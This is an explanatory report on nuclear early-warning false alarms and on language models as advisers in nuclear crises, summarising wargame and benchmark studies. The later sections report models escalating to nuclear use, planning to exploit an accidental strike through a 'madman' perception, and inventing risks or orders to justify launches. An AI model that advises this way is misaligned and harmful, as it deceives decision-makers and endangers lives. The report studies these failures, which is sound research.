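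Displaying uncertainty could make a small staff more effective. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and marks the six with the lowest confidence scores, one reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of the six. This works well if most of the errors are among those six. But the model that gave a tractor a 94% score for "tank" would not have marked it. Image-recognition software might not have marked the Minab school either, since it could have detected a building at the listed coordinates with high confidence. Reviewers might then give the 54 unmarked targets even less attention than before, because the display implies that they are correct.

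The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that a person who defers to an AI can formally make the decision while only watching the AI make it. It proposes testing nuclear decision aids with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Planted errors would make these tests more informative, because an operator who approves 100 correct recommendations in a row may be checking them carefully or not checking them.

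## False alarms in nuclear early warning

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. Some of these false alarms reached senior officials, who had only minutes to work out what was wrong.

### The minutes available

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Infrared satellites that the United States introduced around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radar can confirm a satellite warning only after the warheads rise above the horizon, when about 15 minutes remain.

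Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. These figures suggest a rough timetable for an attack from Russian silos, with an assumed five minutes for the president's decision and another five for sending the order and launching.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Satellites detect the exhaust, and duty officers begin to confer |
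| 15 | Radars pick up the warheads |
| 15–20 | Officers compare the satellite and radar data and brief the president |
| 20–25 | The president decides |
| 25–30 | The order reaches the crews, and missiles leave their silos |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

Hays suggests that a report from today's infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president without other evidence. This earlier briefing would give the president more time, but it would rely on only one kind of sensor.

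A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive too soon for this timetable. In the late 1960s, American coastal radars gave three to seven minutes of warning of such a launch. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to report a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom wrote afterwards that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

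Some directions may also lack radar to confirm a warning. Hays points out that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from the south.

### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing back after sensors report incoming missiles but before the warheads land. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. False alarms are so dangerous because leaders can fire before any warheads land. If leaders wait instead, a false alarm ends after half an hour without an explosion.

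The argument for firing early is that an enemy knows where the fixed silos are and could destroy the missiles inside, along with the leaders and radio links needed to order a response. The main argument against it is that submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president who waited could still retaliate even if the silo missiles were lost. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became an established part of war planning. Earlier procedures had put more weight on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

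### Test data on a live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The system automatically sent the warning to other command centres, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers had incorrectly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of money.

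Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of how officers caught the error. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received sensor data both directly and through NORAD, and within a minute their staff noticed that the two didn't match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally, and neither they nor the satellites had detected any. Brown said officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the test data and eight for NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

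Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether any nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none did, and the State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) gave NATO allies the same assurance. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, and Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had the best information but also a reason to be reassuring. The State Department's message is less reliable because it wrongly explained why the fighters took off.

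In Gates's more alarming account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that officers held a conference call early that morning.

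### A 46-cent chip, 1980

After the November alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules for the test computer had ruled out a repeat. Seven months later, a different fault caused two more false warnings of attack.

NORAD's computers regularly sent other command centres a message giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally 000. On 3 June 1980 a failed 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that the fault was in a small computer that only relayed messages. The sensors and NORAD's main computer had not reported an attack, and officers recognised the error within two or three minutes.

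By then, Strategic Air Command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Brown explained that crews had to prepare for take-off on any warning, however unlikely, because a missile could destroy their bombers on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after officers had found the warning to be false, and stayed in the air for several hours.

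The same error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause. In July Brown reported that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, blamed the chip and lax test procedures, and put the cost of fixing both at more than $16 million. The Pentagon also acknowledged that the message design was at fault. A format that let the receiving computer check for corrupted digits could have caught the error without requiring anyone to judge whether an attack was plausible.

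### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Soviet ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out the launches, because missiles just launched from the United States would still have been below their horizon.

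Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. He said he had been only about half sure, and knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

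US-Soviet relations were tense, as Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported a real attack, senior officers and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe him and decide to fire. He removed a serious danger by not reporting one, but nobody knows how likely his superiors would have been to stop a launch.

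### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose staff activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was heading away from Russia.

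Specialists disagree about how close this came to disaster. Some doubt that Yeltsin ever faced a real decision, and Russia's relations with the United States were fairly good at the time.

Unlike the other three alarms, this one began with a real rocket. A satellite would have confirmed the radar's report and made the operators more confident in a wrong conclusion. The United States had a milder alarm of the same kind in March 1980. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The launches were not unusual in themselves, but the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers held an emergency conference. More sensors of the same quality can't resolve such a case. Officers need advance notice of the launch or enough time to see where the missile is going.

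### What the historical alarms show

None of these four alarms involved machine learning, so we can't use them to estimate how often it would fail. They show that a warning can be false even when the sensors have worked correctly, as happened in 1979 and 1980. A trained model that received the corrupted messages would have had the same wrong numbers as the people who read them.

Brown told Carter there was no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of an ambiguous computer reading. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, disagreed, arguing that officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if there had been a serious crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* similarly attributes officers' initial scepticism in 1979 to low tensions.

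The record can't settle this disagreement, because even a system that was far too dangerous could have come through every false alarm without a war. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. At least five more followed between October 1979 and June 1980. If each of these 12 alarms had had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been a 54% chance that none of them did.

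### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The base-rate problem that affects target recognition is far worse in missile warning, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

probability of attack given an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability of an attack in a given hour, d is the probability that the sensor detects a real attack, and f is the probability of a false alarm in an hour without one. If p is 1 in 10 million, d is 99% and f is 1 in 100,000, the formula gives a probability of about 1% that an alarm reflects a real attack. These numbers are invented, and no one can measure p.

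Over 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, there would be one attack on average and 100 false alarms. An officer who hears the alarm should therefore expect it to be false, even though the sensor raises a false alarm only about once in 11 years. The real American system did worse, with seven false alarms in 18 years, or about one every 2.6 years.

Now suppose the sensor is a satellite system, and officers check its alarms against a radar that also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly shows an attack in one of every 1,000 checks. If the radar's errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the radar will confirm only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. The expected number of false alarms in 10 million hours falls from 100 with the satellites alone to 0.1 that both systems report. An alarm that both systems report is about 91% likely to be real.

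This depends almost entirely on whether the radar's errors are independent of the satellites' errors. If the radar repeats half of the satellites' errors, about 50 false alarms will appear on both systems for each real attack, so a confirmed alarm has only about a 2% chance of being real.

| Evidence | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1% |
| Satellite alarm, confirmed by an independent radar | 91% |
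| Satellite alarm, confirmed by a radar that repeats half of the satellites' errors | 2% |
| Satellite alarm, with an independent radar showing nothing | 0.01% |

The last row resembles the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when working sensors detected no missiles. The data links that bypassed NORAD's computer mattered so much in those cases because an officer who received the radar data only through that computer might have seen missiles on every screen.

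If the probability of an attack rises to 1 in 10,000 per hour in a crisis, the satellite alarm alone is 91% likely to be real, although the satellites work as before. This reasoning is sound if the estimate is right, but a frightened leader may overestimate the danger. If the true probability is still 1 in 10 million per hour, the leader will be 91% sure that the alarm is real when the chance is only 1%.

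### What machine learning would add

A model that learns from examples has no real nuclear attacks to learn from, but it can learn from missile tests. Brown mentioned 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were flying in harmless directions. Ten years of tests at that rate would provide 500 to 600 examples, which might teach a model what a launch looks like. But tests usually involve few missiles and familiar sites, so a model would learn little from them about how an attack by hundreds of missiles would appear to sensors under jamming or bombardment.

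Engineers would have to fill this gap with synthetic data from simulated attacks. The model would then learn what the simulation's designers expect an attack to look like. In the false alarm of 1979, the data on NORAD's screens came from a simulated Soviet attack, and a model trained on similar simulations might have been very confident that the attack was real. Officers caught the error by comparing the display with data from the sensors, which a model can do only if it receives that data separately.

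Unfamiliar events can also cause false alarms. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. A model that had never encountered such echoes might have confidently labelled them an attack, just as the recogniser mistook a tractor for a tank. The sunlight that triggered the false warning from Soviet satellites in 1983 could have caused the same error. Petrov rejected that warning partly because of his beliefs about American strategy, which a model that only classified infrared images could not have taken into account. Designers could add a rule that an attack by five missiles is improbable, but the rule would fail if an enemy did begin with five.

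Machine learning could also make separate checks less independent. If engineers train the satellite and radar models on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation may cause errors in both. If a single model merges all the data, officers might not see when the satellite and radar data conflict.

The Pentagon plans to use many more satellites. A large fleet is harder to destroy, and satellites with different designs could provide more independent evidence, but satellites that run the same detection software could all produce the same error. Hays asks how commanders should weigh data from these newer satellites, many of which have not passed the strict certification required for nuclear command.

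### Could machine learning improve warning?

The case for machine learning is strongest where real examples are plentiful. Satellites constantly record sunlight, clouds and ordinary rocket launches. A model trained on years of these recordings might have recognised the reflections that Petrov's system misidentified as missiles. Hays reports that developers are already exploring AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data. Shanahan, who is generally wary of AI in nuclear command, lists better early warning among its possible benefits.

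Reducing false alarms would help, but not if it made the satellites and radar less independent of each other. Suppose that machine learning cuts the satellites' false alarms from 1 in 100,000 per hour to 1 in a million. A satellite alarm alone would then be about 9% likely to be real, up from 1%. But if the upgrade also made the radar repeat half of the satellites' remaining errors, an alarm confirmed by both would be only about 16% likely to be real, down from 91% with the older, independent sensors. Leaders would face fewer false alarms from the satellites but more that both systems confirmed, about five in 10 million hours, up from 0.1.

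Machine learning would therefore be safer if used to help officers find contradictions. Software could warn them when a display shows 200 missiles and the radar feed shows none, while leaving both visible. Ordinary rules might catch this mismatch just as well. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) noted that leaders can gain decision time in several ways, some of them possibly less risky than AI. Giving up launch under attack would gain the most time but would risk losing the silo missiles.

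Some participants also feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions, because quick analysis encourages leaders to act quickly. They counted early warning among the less risky uses of AI, at least where rule-based software combines data. But they concluded that AI is most dangerous where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people can't easily check the output. Software that judges whether an attack is under way fits that description. It would also be hard to test, because at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 hours, testers would wait about 11 years on average to see one.

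### Known uses in the United States, Russia and China

American warning systems have used automation for decades. Hays describes early radars that automatically filtered out clutter and 1970s satellites that detected the heat of missile exhaust. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States now uses rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres. It adds that the military is probably exploring machine learning, but it's unclear whether it is considering generative AI. Much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI.

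Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. The workshop's participants believed that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Software that follows fixed rules counts as AI under the broad definition used at the workshop, but many people would call it ordinary automation. Both accounts could be true of a system with a lot of automation and little or no machine learning.

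Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command. He doesn't name any systems, so his statement is better evidence of the militaries' ambitions than of what they have installed. Using language models to advise leaders in a crisis would be different from using AI to process sensor data.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia has been replacing its Soviet-era warning satellites and radars, but reveals little about the software that interprets their data. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe new warning satellites and radars, along with preparations to launch some missiles on warning. If that is correct, China will become more exposed to false alarms, whether or not it uses AI. Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workshop participants worried that a state might assume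 the worst and believe a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a nearly automatic launch system often called the Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system could begin a semi-automatic nuclear strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

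The main dispute is over how much those officers decided for themselves. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people involved in the project, wrote that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. If so, a launch still required human action, though the officers might have had little reason to refuse once the conditions were met. Blair was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people and relied on so much automation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait out an ambiguous warning and would be less tempted to launch under attack.

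Perimeter's current status is also uncertain. The National Security Archive could trace its history only up to the early 1990s, but the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

As the National Security Archive describes Perimeter, a false missile warning alone should not trigger it, because the system must also detect nuclear explosions. This makes it safer in one respect than a policy of launching on warning. But its conditions are not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or terrorists, could both set off the sensors and cut contact with the leadership. The officers in the bunker would then be the only remaining check, and they might have no way to find out what had happened.

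## Language models as advisers in nuclear crises

A leader in a nuclear crisis sees very little raw information. Staff condense sensor readings, intercepted messages and diplomatic reports into a short briefing, estimate what the enemy will do next, and prepare a few options. A language model could do any of this work, and a mistake in its text could change the leader's decision even if the model had no authority to launch weapons.

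### Influence without launch authority

Suppose 300 intelligence reports arrive in an hour during a conventional war, including two about a rival's missile launchers leaving their base for a planned exercise. If a model's one-page summary mentions the launchers but not the exercise, the movement will look like preparation for an attack.

A model could also predict how the rival would respond. If it predicts that the rival would probably back down after a nuclear threat, the leader may decide to make one. If staff use the model to draft and rank options, it could leave out the best one, such as a private message to the rival.

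Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, distinguish models that advise people from models with authority to act. They consider advice the more likely use and the safer one, but warn that decision-makers may come to follow the advice with so little thought that the model effectively makes the decisions. Experiments on automation bias give mixed results about how readily people do this.

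*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let a language model write the briefing on which the decision is based.

### Four flaws in a model's advice

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text, picking one, and repeating. Its output can include made-up facts because a false sentence may be as probable as a true one if both resemble its training text. In an intelligence summary, a made-up report of a submarine leaving port would look like a real one.

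A language model can give different recommendations when asked the same question, because most systems pick each piece of text with some randomness. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, an aide who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but an aide who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. The aide could then show the leader whichever answer the aide preferred. Engineers can reduce the randomness until the model nearly always gives the same answer, but this only hides how likely the other answers were.

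Models are also sensitive to wording, because every word in the prompt affects the probabilities of their possible outputs. For example, asking "How should we respond?" instead of "Should we respond?" assumes that there will be a response.

Finally, models tend to agree with the user. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people often give higher ratings to answers that support their view. An officer who asks for evidence that an attack is coming may therefore get a more convincing case than the intelligence justifies. The nuclear experiments have tested this flaw much less than the others.

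### The first experiments

In each simulation run by Rivera and colleagues, one language model controlled eight imaginary countries as they interacted over 14 simulated days, and a second model described the consequences of their actions. Each day, every country could send any number of messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

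All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the most escalatory and unpredictable, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. This suggests that such training helped, though a model without it is unlikely to be deployed. Rivera and colleagues caution that their prompts probably affected the results.

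Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis over Taiwan. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the main result, the models responded more aggressively than the experts in some cases and changed their responses when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so its results are evidence about escalation in general. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models answer crisis questions in their own words and found that rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

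Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. The more recent experiments used much more capable models, but some of the same problems appeared.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

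The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the number Payne used to score it. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target rather than a city) 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

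Every game included nuclear signalling by at least one side. Payne reports that 95% of the 21 games included tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats against cities. The first figure may be a little too high, because it counts every action scored at 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats. Strategic threats without earlier nuclear use occurred three times. Even if those were three separate games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon, at least 17 games (81%) included a nuclear strike.

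The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances that reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

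Only three all-out attacks occurred, and a model deliberately chose just one of them. The game included random accidents, which had a 5% to 15% chance of moving a nuclear-level action one to three steps up the scale. Such accidents caused the other two all-out attacks, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action. In one case it had chosen a final warning. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident moved the action up three steps to an attack on the enemy's population.

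Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. The models could have explained what had happened, but in some cases they planned to exploit it. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and added, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception". These examples suggest that a model told to win might advise a leader to stay silent about an accidental strike, even when an immediate explanation could prevent retaliation. They do not show how often the models reasoned this way.

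The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. That figure includes responses to signals and threats, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies it to cases in which an enemy had used nuclear weapons. After actions at the tactical level or above, the other side de-escalated 18% of the time.

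The games also tested how well the models predicted their opponents' moves. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. This is an easy standard for milder actions, since a forecast of a formal protest would count as correct if the opponent had sent troops across the border. More worryingly, 6% to 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. GPT-5.2 instead chose the tactical strikes that became an all-out attack.

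### How Payne's rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's game, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that held back against an aggressive opponent lost territory every turn. The outcome was mutual destruction only if both sides chose an all-out attack in the same turn, so an all-out attack by one side could win. The models could see the territory change after each turn, whether or not they knew the exact formulas.

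A threat against cities also gained more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon. Before that, it counted only as a lesser threat. Payne designed this rule to keep threats separate from use, but under it a tactical strike made later threats against cities more valuable.

The scenarios pushed in the same direction. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that success required decisive nuclear action. Two of the three all-out attacks occurred in this scenario. Alarmed generals could give real leaders similar advice, so it is useful to know how a model responds to it. But a model that recommends a first strike after being told that only a first strike can succeed is partly repeating its instructions.

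Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances in games without a scenario deadline and in all eight appearances in games with one. It lost every game it played against other models without a deadline, and won 75% of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model may look restrained in one test and behave aggressively in another. That conclusion is sound, but the deadline may not be the cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also included the first-strike warning and a threat to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate these effects.

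### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues removed the scoring and asked models directly for recommendations. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team produced 9,514 prompts from these by changing the country that needed advice and adding sentences to some versions. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

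The escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of responses, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, although it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

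The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11% its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. DeepSeek mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 42% of prompts. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers used a setting that allows a normal amount of randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. But a staff officer who asks once cannot tell whether another run would have given the opposite advice.

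A model can give consistent advice across runs that is still incautious or wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the countries, since Pakistan's strategy does threaten early nuclear use. But a model that exaggerated these differences could lead one country to expect nuclear threats that its rival had no plan to make.

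In some versions, the researchers added one sentence calling the situation a threat to national survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, often by saying that some officials favoured it. These additions raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, but had no clear effect on the other five models. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether a model goes along with the people around it. But the added sentences did not state what the user wanted, and they also made the situation sound more dangerous, which is a legitimate reason to change the advice.

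Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among the companies developing language-model systems for military decisions. The company therefore has an interest in how such models are judged, but the team has released its scenarios, prompts and responses so that others can check the results.

### Changing the language of the prompt

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a model gives the same advice in different languages. The model advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Nine rounds had already taken place, and the model made a single decision in round 10, on an 11-level scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would eliminate Beta without retaliation and win the game immediately.

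Touchent ran nine models 30 times each in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead. The prompts did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often each model launched when Alpha was far ahead, with 55% of the resource to Beta's 10%.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
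| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

These were all-out attacks on a defenceless country, and they were unnecessary. Alpha was certain to win if it played level 8, because Beta could not go higher and equal levels left the balance unchanged. GPT-5.2 nevertheless justified one launch by the need to remove "residual uncertainty", a risk it had invented. Sonnet justified another by inventing an order to maximise control of the resource, when its instructions were only to control more than Beta. A hurried reader could easily miss either invention.

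Asking Sonnet in Japanese made the biggest difference when the two countries were level, cutting launches from 93% to 17%. When Alpha was losing, the rate fell only from 97% to 90%. Asking in Japanese, as the paper's title suggests, would therefore be poor safety advice. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in every language. Changing the language could also increase launches, as French and Portuguese did for Gemini Pro.

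In a further test with Sonnet, Touchent separately varied the language of the prompt and the language in which the model had to write its reasoning. The reasoning language had a larger effect on the launch rate than the prompt language. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93% when the model reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%, respectively.

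In the same test, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about reasoning. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised the rate to 93%, even though nothing about Alpha or Beta had changed.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. In the English runs with Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in only one of the 13 responses that used moral language, but in 11 of the 17 that did not. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the moral language and the restraint may have had a common cause. Subtle differences in wording could also have contributed, since Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts. But translation cannot explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

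### Why the percentages differ so much

Payne concludes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues find that models almost always avoid nuclear use, which is consistent with the taboo. The findings differ partly because Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, which averaged 31 decisions across both sides, while Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2% is a share of single answers.

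If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games with 31 decisions would include at least one. If the chance were 10%, 96% would. Decisions in a game are not independent, because one strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a small chance of a strike in each answer can add up to a large chance over a whole crisis. A model that advised a leader many times a day would resemble the game more than a single question.

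All three studies from 2026 included GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its appearances without scenario deadlines and in 100% with them. In every version of Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93% of runs. These figures measure different things, but such a wide range makes it unlikely that the model has a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons that any test would reveal. A defence ministry would have to test the model with the exact prompts, documents and tasks it planned to use.

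### Can a game stand in for a crisis?

Games may encourage models to treat nuclear war as a contest with points. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore do not show how the same models would respond to an official who described a real crisis, and some might refuse to answer. Rivera and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated.

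Forced choices can distort the results too. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. The alternatives they proposed usually combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives proposed across all subjects included a nuclear element. The original choices also left out consulting allies, sending a private signal and asking for more information, which may be the best response to a doubtful warning.

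The experiments leave out most of the people who would surround a real leader. In Payne's games, a single model plays the president, with no officers on a conference call to question its assessment and no radar crew to contradict it. A bad recommendation would face more obstacles in the American system than in the game. How many it would overcome depends on how people respond to a model's advice, and none of the three studies from 2026 tests this. Researchers could test it by comparing the decisions of experienced officials in teams that receive a model's advice and teams that don't.

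Such a comparison would also provide the human baseline that the three studies lack. In one of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes. In the example they publish, Gemini recommends a nuclear threat, and many human officials might do the same. Without officials' answers, nobody can tell whether a threat rate of 8% to 22% is unusually high. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but those models are out of date and had no option to use nuclear weapons.

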